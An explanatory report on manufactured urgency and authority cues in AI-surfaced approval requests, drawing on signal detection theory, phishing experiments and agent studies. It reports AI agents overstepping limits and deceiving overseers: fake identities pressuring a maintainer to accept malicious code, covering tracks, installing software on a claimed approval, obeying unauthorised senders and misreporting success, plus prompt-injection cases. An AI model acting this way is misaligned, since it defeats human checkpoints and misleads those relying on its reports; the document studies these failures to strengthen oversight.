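# Manufactured urgency in AI requests and the human approval checkpoint

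## What an approval checkpoint does and what counts as manufactured urgency

An approval checkpoint is a point at which an AI system must stop until a person approves or refuses a proposed action. Software companies build checkpoints into AI tools that can spend money, delete files or send messages on someone's behalf. Lawmakers rely on the same idea. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. A checkpoint's value depends on the judgement of the person deciding, which manufactured urgency might impair. Manufactured urgency is a claim that a decision must be made quickly when the facts do not support that claim.

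A hypothetical manufacturing firm runs a finance agent, an AI system that reads incoming invoices and prepares payments. At 4:30 pm the agent asks an accounts clerk to approve a $48,000 payment to a regular supplier, into a bank account the supplier has never used before. The agent adds that the deadline is 5 pm and that the finance director has agreed.

Fraudsters were sending clerks messages like this long before AI agents existed. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes a scam aimed at people who make legitimate fund transfers, often through a hijacked email account, and the FBI puts the losses reported for 2025 at $3 billion. With an AI agent, the clerk now gets the request from the firm's own software, which has handled hundreds of honest invoices. This is called an AI-surfaced request because it reaches the reviewer through an AI system, whether the AI wrote the wording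 or passed it on.

### What the clerk sees and what approval sets in motion

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers build AI agents to pursue goals that users often state in ordinary language, and give them tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. While a chatbot produces one answer to one query, an agent carries out many steps without anyone directing each of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents do this faster than their users can meaningfully review. By the time the request reaches the clerk, the finance agent has read the invoice, picked up the new account number from somewhere and filled in the payment form, all without the clerk watching.

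The usual approval prompt does little to fill the gap. To judge an action, a reviewer has to know what the user originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen and how the earlier steps connect the two. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, argue that conventional prompts describe only part of the coming action and leave out the original permission and the earlier steps. Their example also involves supplier invoices. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but a planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. In the clerk's case, the prompt doesn't show where the account number came from, so it would look the same whether the source was a verified supplier record or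 an email that arrived at noon.

The reasons on the screen also deserve some suspicion, because the AI model usually writes them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs a model and carries its requests to the user, includes a problem case in which the model attaches a calm reason to a dangerous command. The deadline and the director's agreement are also text that the model composed or copied, and they may be true, but appearing in the request does not make them true.

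If the clerk approves, the agent sends the instruction to the bank. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval interfaces that range from a plain choice between allow and deny to tiers that grant different permissions afterwards, so the clerk should know whether approval covers one payment or every later payment to that account. The firm may not be able to recover money once it is sent. The FBI tells victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately and warns that banks' policies on recovery differ. If the clerk refuses, the supplier waits and the firm may pay a late fee. If the clerk does nothing, the request usually stays pending, since four of the five harnesses tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer. A real 5 pm deadline therefore tends to come from a contract or a bank's cut-off time and seldom from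 the checkpoint itself.

No firm could have a person approve every step an agent takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A large payment to an unfamiliar account is a very clear candidate for human approval.

### Urgent words and actual deadlines

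An urgency cue is wording or design that presents a decision as one to make quickly, such as "by 5 pm", a red banner or a countdown. An authority cue is wording or design that presents an action as wanted or backed by a person or body with power or expertise, such as a statement that the finance director has agreed. Security specialists also list the two separately. Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale*, which describes a US government method for rating phishing emails, puts a sense of urgency under a message's language and posing as a supervisor or authority figure under common tactics.

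Time pressure is a real limit on how long someone has to decide. It can exist without any urgency cue, as when a clerk has sixty more requests in the queue and an hour left in the shift. An urgency cue that the facts do not support is manufactured urgency, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

Suppose the invoice really is due at 5 pm and the agent announces this in capitals as a final warning. The alarming style is an urgency cue and the clerk is under time pressure, but the deadline is not manufactured. The other claims in the request need to be checked separately. If the agent also says the supplier will halt deliveries, but the contract provides only for a small late fee, that part of the urgency is manufactured even though the deadline is real.

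If the agent writes "Payment due today, 5 pm" when the supplier's terms allow another thirty days, that is manufactured urgency, even though the wording is plain. A filter that looks for exclamation marks and words like "immediately" would miss it, and so might a clerk trained only to spot pushy emails.

In the last hard case, someone else invented the 5 pm deadline, and the agent found it in an email, had nothing in its records to contradict it, and repeated it in good faith. This still counts as manufactured urgency, because the clerk reads the same words and runs the same risk as if the agent had made the deadline up. A definition based on intent would also be hard to use at a checkpoint, because the reviewer can't look up a motive the way they can look up a due date.

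Even a real deadline doesn't show who owns the bank account being paid. Authority is less simple, because a finance director's agreement can be a good reason to pay. But the director may have agreed to the invoice last week, before the account number changed, so an authority cue can be accurate without covering what needs approval.

A false deadline can make a person hurry, which in practice blurs the line between a cue and actual time pressure. Medical Xpress (2009) reported an experiment in which DeDonno, of Case Western Reserve University, gave 163 people a card-choosing task, telling one group that the time allotted was insufficient and the other that it was typically enough. DeDonno concluded that feeling short of time affects people. Checkpoint designers still need to know whether the limit is real, because people facing a real limit need more time or less work, while those facing a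 false one need to be told the truth about the deadline.

### Three ways a checkpoint can weaken

Suppose the account belongs to a fraudster and the clerk approves the payment. The general term for this is overreliance, which means following an AI's advice or proposal when it is wrong. The term describes only the outcome, and at least three different causes would look the same in the log.

The wording may have persuaded the clerk. In that case, the clerk noticed the new account and had time to look into it, but approved the payment because of the deadline and the director's name. Persuasion need not change what the clerk believes about the payment. A clerk who has doubts may still approve it to avoid an argument with the finance director, and Gaube and colleagues count willingness and authority to act among the conditions for effective oversight. The remedy is to make approval depend less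 on the request's claims. Independent confirmation does this directly by checking a claim through a channel that the request did not supply, such as ringing the supplier on the number already on file. The FBI advises businesses to verify account changes through a secondary channel, and its older page *Business Email Compromise* tells readers to be especially wary of anyone who presses them to act quickly. The clerk also needs permission to refuse a request that carries a director's name.

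Alternatively, the clerk really was short of time, because comparing the account with the supplier's record takes four minutes and the clerk had one. In that case, training the clerk to distrust urgent language would help very little, because the language did not cause the mistake. The firm has to make the agent submit payments earlier, give the clerk fewer of them, or make the comparison quicker.

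A clerk who has already approved forty-nine harmless requests that day may also approve the fiftieth without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who no longer pay close attention to what they approve. Attention to each request declines as approvals accumulate. Calmer wording or a longer deadline won't help a clerk who doesn't read the request, but fewer requests or a different reviewer might.

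Gaube and colleagues give some theoretical support for treating these causes separately. They divide monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Too little presentation time and lapses of attention interfere with noticing, whereas prior beliefs and the perceived consequences of a mistake shape interpretation. In practice, the causes will often occur together. A false deadline that persuades the clerk to skip the phone call both misleads the clerk and makes them hurry. Showing the real due date is probably the most useful correction in that case.

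### Measuring how well a reviewer decides

Two rates describe a reviewer's decisions. The catch rate is the share of bad requests the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of sound requests the reviewer refuses. Either rate can be misleading on its own. For example, a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also refuses every sound request.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, combines the two. It assumes that each request produces some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad requests produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer refuses whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells bad requests from sound ones, apart from any general leaning towards yes or no. The leaning depends on where the threshold sits. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999),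 in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which in the terms of a checkpoint are

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A spreadsheet can compute it. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell bad requests from sound ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approval, a negative c means that the reviewer leans towards refusal, and a c of 0 means no leaning. Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

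Suppose a clerk reviews 100 bad and 100 sound requests, all calmly worded, and refuses 80 of the bad ones and 10 of the sound ones. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22. The table compares this result with three others the same clerk might produce if every request carried an urgency cue. All the counts are invented.

| Wording and result | Bad requests refused, of 100 | Sound requests refused, of 100 | d' | c |
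|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Urgent, clerk leans further towards approval | 60 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Urgent, clerk discriminates less well | 60 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Urgent, clerk grows more suspicious | 90 | 20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The catch rate falls from 80% to 60% in two of the urgent results, and only the false refusals show that the causes differ. A clerk who refuses 3 sound requests can still tell good requests from bad but has become more willing to approve, while one who refuses 24 can no longer tell them apart. An experimenter who puts urgent wording only on the bad requests cannot distinguish these results, because the test gives no false refusal rate for urgent requests.

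The suspicious clerk is also realistic. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails written by AI, participants counted urgency or pressure in the message's favour in 52.4% of the comments that took a clear view of it, and against the message in 47.6%. "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?" one participant wrote. These comments show how people explained their judgements, not whether urgency changed what they did, and a clerk may trust the firm's own software more than an email from a stranger.

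Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating discrimination from leaning in the same way for people who check AI outputs. The right remedy can depend on which of the two has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in leaning, and the remedies based on this diagnosis would fail if the inspectors' discrimination had declined.

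Phishing research points to more than one cause of vulnerability. Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that people behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because their ability to detect phishing was limited. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, nonetheless estimated that correcting people's leaning toward trust or suspicion would bring a greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell phishing from legitimate messages. *The Geometry of Suspicion* suggests that people differ mainly in leaning, since its participants discriminated about equally well but set very different thresholds. An average across an accounts department could therefore hide a few clerks who approve nearly everything.

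Hossain and colleagues had 20 volunteers review agents' proposals through a conventional prompt. The volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe proposals and 10 of 120 harmless ones. Those pooled counts give a d' of about 1.26 and a c of about 0.75, which means the volunteers were mediocre at telling unsafe proposals from harmless ones and leaned markedly towards approval, even without a false deadline to hurry them. These figures are rough because pooling works best when reviewers have similar thresholds, and because d' is independent of leaning only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for unsafe and harmless proposals, which cannot be tested with approve-or-refuse data.

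Many organisations record only the share of requests that reviewers approve, which is not enough to judge reviewers by when most requests are sound. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, a careful clerk might refuse 8 of the bad ones and 22 sound ones, while a careless clerk refuses 30 sound ones and none of the bad. Both approve 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve the same share of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The careless clerk's catch rate of zero has no finite z, so Stanislaw and Todorov describe a correction that adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. With this correction, d' is 2.75 for the careful clerk and 0.18 for the careless one.

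*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than the firm's policy grants it. As evidence of real review, it asks for records that include how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't measure the catch rate, the share of bad requests that reviewers stop, because in live work nobody knows which bad requests got through. Measuring the catch rate requires seeded tests, in which the firm places harmless requests built to look bad among the real ones and blocks them before they can take effect.

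## Tracing where the urgency in a request comes from

An accounts clerk who doubts the 5 pm deadline needs to know who first wrote it. The finance agent may have copied it from an email, a document or a web page (relayed urgency). The model may have written it while trying to get the invoice paid (self-written urgency). Or an outsider may have tampered with something the agent reads so that a false deadline would end up in the request (planted urgency).

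The fix depends on where the deadline came from. If it came from a supplier's email, someone can call the supplier. If the agent wrote the deadline itself, the firm needs to change the agent, which may well write another. If someone planted the text, that is a security breach, and every other request that drew on the same material is suspect until someone has checked it.

### The trace each route leaves

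Relayed urgency is the easiest to trace because the deadline, or something close to it, appears in material that the agent read before making the request, and that material has a sender. Comparing the material with the request also shows whether the agent strengthened the wording. If the supplier wrote "we would appreciate payment this week" and the request reads "final deadline today", the agent made up that deadline.

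An agent can act on material that is neither urgent nor meant for an AI. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent in a university lab that installed 107 software components without authorisation after the lead researcher forwarded it an ordinary thread about a developer tool. Six hours earlier the researcher had decided against the tool, and a second agent had passed that decision on. During the later conversation the researcher said "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started in the same turn. Its only basis for claiming approval was that one ambiguous word. Cuadros and Maiga found that the thread appealed to recognised names and suggested that now was the time to act, though a single case can't show that either of these mattered. People who are told that a request has been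 approved should be able to see the approver's own words, as when a clerk reads that the finance director has agreed.

When the model itself adds the urgency to a request, the claim first appears in the model's own output. To confirm this, a reviewer has to check that the claim appears in nothing the agent read beforehand, and the check is only convincing if the log holds all of that material. If the log leaves out one attachment, nobody can tell whether the model invented the deadline or found it there.

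Planted urgency differs from relayed urgency in who put the words there and when. The two look alike at first because both have a source. Warning signs of planting include a supplier record edited by an account that never normally touches it, text that a human reader of the page would not see, and sentences addressed to an AI. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for planting instructions for an AI. A fraudster's email to the accounts inbox could fit either category. A workable rule is to treat it as relayed if the fraudster would have sent the same email to a human clerk, and as planted if the fraudster wrote it for the agent or altered a record that the firm trusts.

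### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The best-documented case of self-written pressure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

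In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer serves as the checkpoint and has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The Record reports that the invented accounts endorsed the agent's work at times chosen to make the endorsements look independent. The agent also argued back, telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

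Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but UK AISI attaches several caveats. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and nobody had told them to stay off the open internet or leave people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although other runs went wrong even when the agent had what it needed. The institute saw a few events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It also could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

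Outside experts interpret the incident differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises the human decisions behind the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers have repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised.

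A follow-up by AISI staff, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to explain the behaviour as a simple misunderstanding. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted its code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model may have recognised the simulation, which limits how far these results apply to real settings. They are still a reason not to rely on asking an agent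 whether its own request is honest, since its answers may not match its conduct.

The incident applies only partly to the clerk. UK AISI describes pressure through apparent supporters and mentions no false deadline, so the case is more about authority cues than urgency cues. The maintainer was also dealing with strangers, while the clerk deals with the firm's own software. A single refusal doesn't show how often people catch such attempts, and UK AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

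### The pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool included in most Linux systems, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone and unpaid. In 2022, several accounts with almost no other online history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin gradually gave maintainer access to Jia Tan, a contributor who had been sending in useful changes since 2021. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Many investigators suspect that one group ran all the accounts, but nobody has publicly proved it.

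The complaints about slow progress were urgency cues, even though they contained no deadline. In the AISI incident, the Mythos 5 agent pressed a maintainer to approve one piece of code, whereas the XZ accounts pressed Collin to let someone else do the approving. Once Jia Tan had a maintainer's powers, adding the backdoor required no one else's approval. A firm that logs every payment request but not changes to its list of approvers would miss this kind of attack.

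The XZ campaign took more than two years, while UK AISI dates all of the agents' unsanctioned behaviour to 25–28 July. If an agent can produce a set of supporters within days, a reviewer can learn very little from the number of accounts backing a request.

### How agents respond to urgent and authoritative text

An agent that reads a pushy email may act on it, so that by the time it asks for approval, the payment form already reflects what the sender wanted. Three recent studies measure how readily this happens, but only one isolates the effect of urgency.

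In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) gave three small open Qwen3 models 52 harmful tasks in a simulated environment. Each task came in six Korean versions with the same goal and tools, including a neutral one, an urgent one and one that invoked a superior. None of the models gave an unsafe answer when they could only reply in text, but when they could use tools, urgent wording produced the most safety violations in all three.

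But the urgent version also told the agent to leave procedural checks until later, which is an instruction as well as a cue. Kim therefore ran a second experiment that removed this instruction and added a neutral comparison text of similar length.

| Model | Urgent, with instruction to postpone checks | Urgent, without that instruction | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
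| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 8.3% | 6.4% |

The percentages are shares of runs with a safety violation. Every model had a higher violation rate with the urgent text than with the comparison text, but none of the differences is statistically significant. For each of the two smaller models, the rates differed on only three of the 52 tasks, all with more violations under urgency. Three differences are too few for this test to reach significance, because they would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if urgency had no effect. For the largest model, six tasks got worse under urgency and four got better. The comparison text asked the agent to review the request calmly, which might have exaggerated the contrast, though its violation rates were no lower than those of the plain requests in the first experiment.

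The results for superiors are no stronger. After Kim removed the instruction to skip checks, only the 14B model showed a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold, and that was one of six comparisons with no correction for running several tests. On harmless tasks, urgency had no consistent effect. It raised the smallest model's completion rate from 11.5% to 64.1% but cut the largest model's from 55.1% to 29.5%. The study gives reason to suspect that urgency makes agents less careful and to test the particular model a firm uses, but it doesn't establish a general effect.

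The evidence that agents obey people who have no right to instruct them is much stronger. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps. They ran each task in its original form and again with an added message in which someone other than the user contradicted the user's instructions, for example by asking for a payment to go elsewhere. With this message added, the models failed on average 42.2% of the tasks they had previously completed. Strong models were not safer, with Claude Fable 5.1 falling from 96.6% to 45.6% and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 66.7%.

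In another version of each task, Lia and Dipta combined that message with other hazards, including text planted in a record. Agents followed the unauthorised person in 46.2% of the runs where they read the message, and the planted text in 19.5% of the runs where they read it. They seem to have learned to be somewhat suspicious of hidden instructions, but not of an ordinary message from a plausible contact. They complied about as often when money or passwords were at stake as when the change was easy to reverse. In about half of the runs where an agent read the person's message, it acted on the message and told the user that the task had succeeded.

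Senders in that study did not need to claim any rank, so the study tests something broader than an authority cue. The planted text also did far more damage in a text message than in an email, so the comparison between the two hazards depends on how the researchers built them. For the finance agent, the most likely problem is still a routine email from a "supplier contact" with new bank details, which the agent accepts and then reports to the clerk as a completed update.

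In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent submit a proposal and another approve or reject it against a written policy. The reviews covered data protection, computer code and research methods, and every proposal had grounds for rejection. The researchers told some of the proposing agents to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer and compared approval rates with runs in which they gave no such instruction. Telling the agent to deceive the reviewer raised the approval rate by 31.2 percentage points, telling it to persuade by 18.9 and telling it to coerce by 5.7. Appeals to authority were the most common technique in the persuasion conversations, appearing in 87% of them.

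Threats were easier for the reviewing agents to recognise. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. False statements of fact worked better, which suggests that a reviewer can resist open pressure well and still approve a request because of an invented deadline. Some of the rise in approvals comes from the study's design, since agents under instruction could keep arguing after a rejection, while the other conversations stopped at the first decision. Because no proposal was sound, the study has no false refusal rate and can't show whether reviewers became worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones or more inclined to approve any proposal. These findings and limits matter to a firm considering having an AI screen requests before the clerk sees them.

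### How often agents add pressure unprompted

There is little evidence on how often deployed models add urgency that nobody asked for. UK AISI saw no clear indication that agents outside testing behave as its test agents did. Anthropic describes one related case from ordinary use. A maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published an attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. A single case like this shows that unprompted pressure is possible, but not how often it happens.

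The closest figure to a rate of invented deadlines comes from Smith and colleagues, who found false claims in 3.5% of conversations when they did not instruct the proposing agent to influence the reviewer. That figure covers false claims of every kind, and it comes from artificial scenarios and short conversations that left less room for such claims. The share of real approval requests with an invented deadline could be much higher or lower.

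When researchers in the same study told agents to persuade the reviewer, the share of conversations with a false claim rose to 57%, even though the instructions forbade making things up. A firm that tells its finance agent to get invoices approved promptly may be asking for something similar. It can check by counting how many of the agent's requests contain an urgent claim that matches nothing the agent had read.

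### What to record

The firm can make that count only if it can trace each claim to its source. The table uses invented details to show what a record of those sources might contain for the clerk's $48,000 request.

| Claim in the request | Where it first appears | Who could have written it there | What the firm's own records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment is due at 5 pm today | Email received at 12:04 | Anyone who knows the address | Contract allows another 30 days |
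| The finance director has agreed | The agent's request | The model | Director approved the invoice last week, before the account changed |
| The supplier has a new bank account | Attachment to the 12:04 email | Anyone who knows the address | Supplier record still lists the old account |

The deadline and the account number come from the same email, so neither confirms the other. The director's agreement is real but doesn't cover the new account. The clerk could see both points in under a minute, without judging whether the request sounds pushy.

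To fill in the table, the system has to save each item the agent reads, with the time, the channel, the sender and a list of who had permission to edit it. It should save a copy, not just a link, because web pages and shared records change. It also has to keep the copies where the agent cannot alter them. When someone publicly challenged the Mythos 5 agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and The Record reports that this included rewriting the code's history.

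The source of an urgent claim can also get lost during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a standard practice called compaction, in which an agent's software periodically replaces the full history of a task with a summary so that the model can keep working. A deadline that a stranger mentioned in an email can then appear in the summary as a fact, with no sender attached. The log should therefore keep the original material from before each summary, and the summary should include the source of such claims.

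Ordinary software should match claims to sources wherever it can, for instance by searching the saved material for the date or account number in the request. If it finds no match, the request should label the claim as having no known source. Asking the model to cite its own sources is easier, but a model can give bad reasons for a conclusion that suits its task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was not a real person, although many human programmers keep such files.

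The log should also record the agent's actions, not just its words. In one of Kim's runs, a model said in its final answer that it could not carry out the request, but the tool log showed that it had opened a restricted file. The log should include earlier refusals too. The lab agent had acknowledged the decision against the tool, but that decision existed only as a message that the software did not enforce. Cuadros and Maiga recommend turning refusals into constraints that the system enforces. If the clerk turns down the payment at 4:35, the agent should not be able to resubmit it at 4:50 with a more alarming deadline unless the new request shows the refusal and what has changed since.

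If a request cites other people's support, the record should identify the account behind each endorsement and show whether the agent created or controls that account. Even a complete record shows only where a claim came from, not whether it is true. A supplier can be wrong about its own due date, and a fraudster's email can have a clear origin, so the clerk may still have to call the number on file.

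## Judging how far urgent and authoritative wording moves people

Whether the clerk makes that call may depend on how urgent the request sounds. Much of the evidence on how such wording affects people at work comes from phishing tests. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many people fall for them.

### How a phishing field experiment works

Researchers write imitation phishing emails, usually with help from an organisation's security team, and send them to staff without warning during normal work. Each email contains a link, and a server records who follows it. In some experiments the link opens a copy of the organisation's login page, so the server can also record who tries to log in. A final page explains the test, often with a short lesson on spotting phishing. To measure the effect of an urgency cue, the researchers write two versions of an email that differ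 only in that cue and decide at random who gets which. Any difference in click rate then comes from the cue or from chance.

Many published phishing experiments lack a clearly described control group. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, pooled 48 papers and found only eight that had one. On average, 21% of people did what the phishing email asked, but the figure ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the conditions.

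Much of that variation probably comes from the topic. In one study that Sommestad and Karlzén cite, 0.3% of people fell for a credit card scam, while 37% fell for an email about course registration. When experimenters tried different scams on the same population, the more successful one drew on average 5.9 times the response of the other. That figure is inflated because Sommestad and Karlzén decided which scam was stronger after seeing the results, so the ratio could never fall below 1.

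*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) avoided this problem. Security staff at a US financial technology firm rated the difficulty of 19 emails using the US government's Phish Scale, and 12,511 employees each received one. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. The hard emails had few visible mistakes and also resembled messages that employees normally get, so the comparison can't separate the effect of polish from that of topic.

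An email's topic can also happen to match the reader's situation. Sommestad and Karlzén describe a test that used a fake notice of a missed voice call, which people who had missed a call found more believable. An invoice from a regular supplier is likewise more believable to an accounts clerk, even without a deadline. A click rate therefore measures how one group responded to one email. It is very weak evidence of the effect of urgency unless the test also included a calmer version of the same email.

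### What the experiments found

*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports the experiment that best separates the effect of cues from that of topic. In January 2024, the researchers sent 12 different emails to about 7,000 accounts at a German university hospital. The emails varied ten features, each with two settings, such as urgent or not urgent. Each setting appeared in six emails, which were split evenly between the two settings of every other feature. Of the staff, 31% clicked and 26% tried to log in on the fake page. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share who tried to log in.

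| Feature of the email | All staff | Administration and IT staff |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens a loss instead of offering a gain | +6.7 | +8.6 |
| Arrives in the morning, not the afternoon | +5.6 | +2.4 |
| Concerns payroll, not an email account | +5.5 | +2.3 |
| Plain text, not formatted | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| Urgent wording | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Formal closing with the hospital's real contact details | +2.9 | +1.1 |
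| Arrives on Friday, not Monday | +2.7 | +3.7 |
| Greets the recipient by name | +2.2 | −2.7 |
| Comes from an internal address | +0.2 | +2.9 |
| Alarm words such as "ACHTUNG" | −1.6 | −6.3 |

Every effect of 2.7 points or more is statistically significant for staff as a whole, but only the effect of threatening a loss is significant for administration and IT staff.

Urgent wording raised the share of people who tried to log in from about 24.5% to about 27.5%. The effect was clearest among medical staff, at 7.8 points, and close to zero among nurses and similar staff. Administration and IT staff are the nearest match to an accounts clerk, but that group had 1,199 people, so the margin of error is about five points either way. Urgency could have had no effect on them, or more than twice the effect in the table.

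Threatening a loss worked better than telling people to hurry. The loss emails warned that an account or service would close, while the gain emails offered access to a new system. Approval requests often attach a loss to a deadline, as when the finance agent adds that the supplier will halt deliveries. If a firm deletes the false deadline but leaves an unverified threat in the request, it may have removed the less persuasive of the two.

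The hospital experiment is less informative about authority, because it varied the sender's address and the closing lines but didn't test an order from a superior. The internal address made almost no difference. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that staff may disregard the part of an address after the @ sign.

Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, studied far more people but without such a balanced design. They analysed nine simulated emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks and rated each email for authority and urgency. Employees were more likely to click on emails that contained authority cues. De Bona and Paci (2020), in *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks*, compared the two cues among 191 employees of an Italian company and found urgency more effective.

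Authority seems to have backfired in a university experiment. For *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks* (2014), Wright, Jensen and colleagues sent phishing messages to more than 2,600 people. Recipients were more vulnerable to techniques that left them feeling free to choose and less vulnerable to those that relied on an invented shared past. Sommestad and Karlzén, describing what appears to be the same experiment, report that invoking an authority worked less well than other techniques and was associated with lower compliance after controlling for those techniques and gender. Emails that stressed scarcity and swift action had a response rate of roughly 9%, about the same as the roughly 10% for friendly, humorous ones. The result for authority fits Wright and colleagues' explanation, since an order from above leaves recipients little room for choice.

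Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested what happens when an email combines several tactics. They sent 153 employees one of four versions of a notice about a new dress code. PNNL's *Stressed for a Bit?* (2023) gives the click rates:

| Tactic in the notice | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Urgency ("acknowledge the changes immediately") | 49% |
| Threat of disciplinary action | 47% |
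| Authority (the Office of General Counsel) | 38% |
| All three together | 31% |

The researchers had expected the combination to do best. Dustin Arendt, one of the team, suggested that too many tactics at once may make the manipulation obvious. That is plausible, but each version went to only about 38 people. Even if the urgent and combined versions worked equally well, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. No version left out all three tactics, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any of them raised clicks.

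*Phishing in the Wild*, the journal article on the experiment, reports other predictors of clicking, including how suspicious people were of the email and how distressed they felt about their work. People answered questionnaires on both after the email arrived, so having fallen for it may have influenced some answers. About 1% of staff click in PNNL's routine phishing tests, but even the least successful dress-code notice drew about thirty times as many clicks. The researchers had tailored the notice to the laboratory, which seems to have mattered much more than the choice of tactic.

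In their meta-analysis, Sommestad and Karlzén estimate that an established tactic, such as referring to authority or urgency, multiplies the response by 2.6 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.7). The equivalent multiplier for urgency at the hospital is about 1.1. The meta-analysis estimate rests on only two studies and covers several tactics together.

### Why the results conflict

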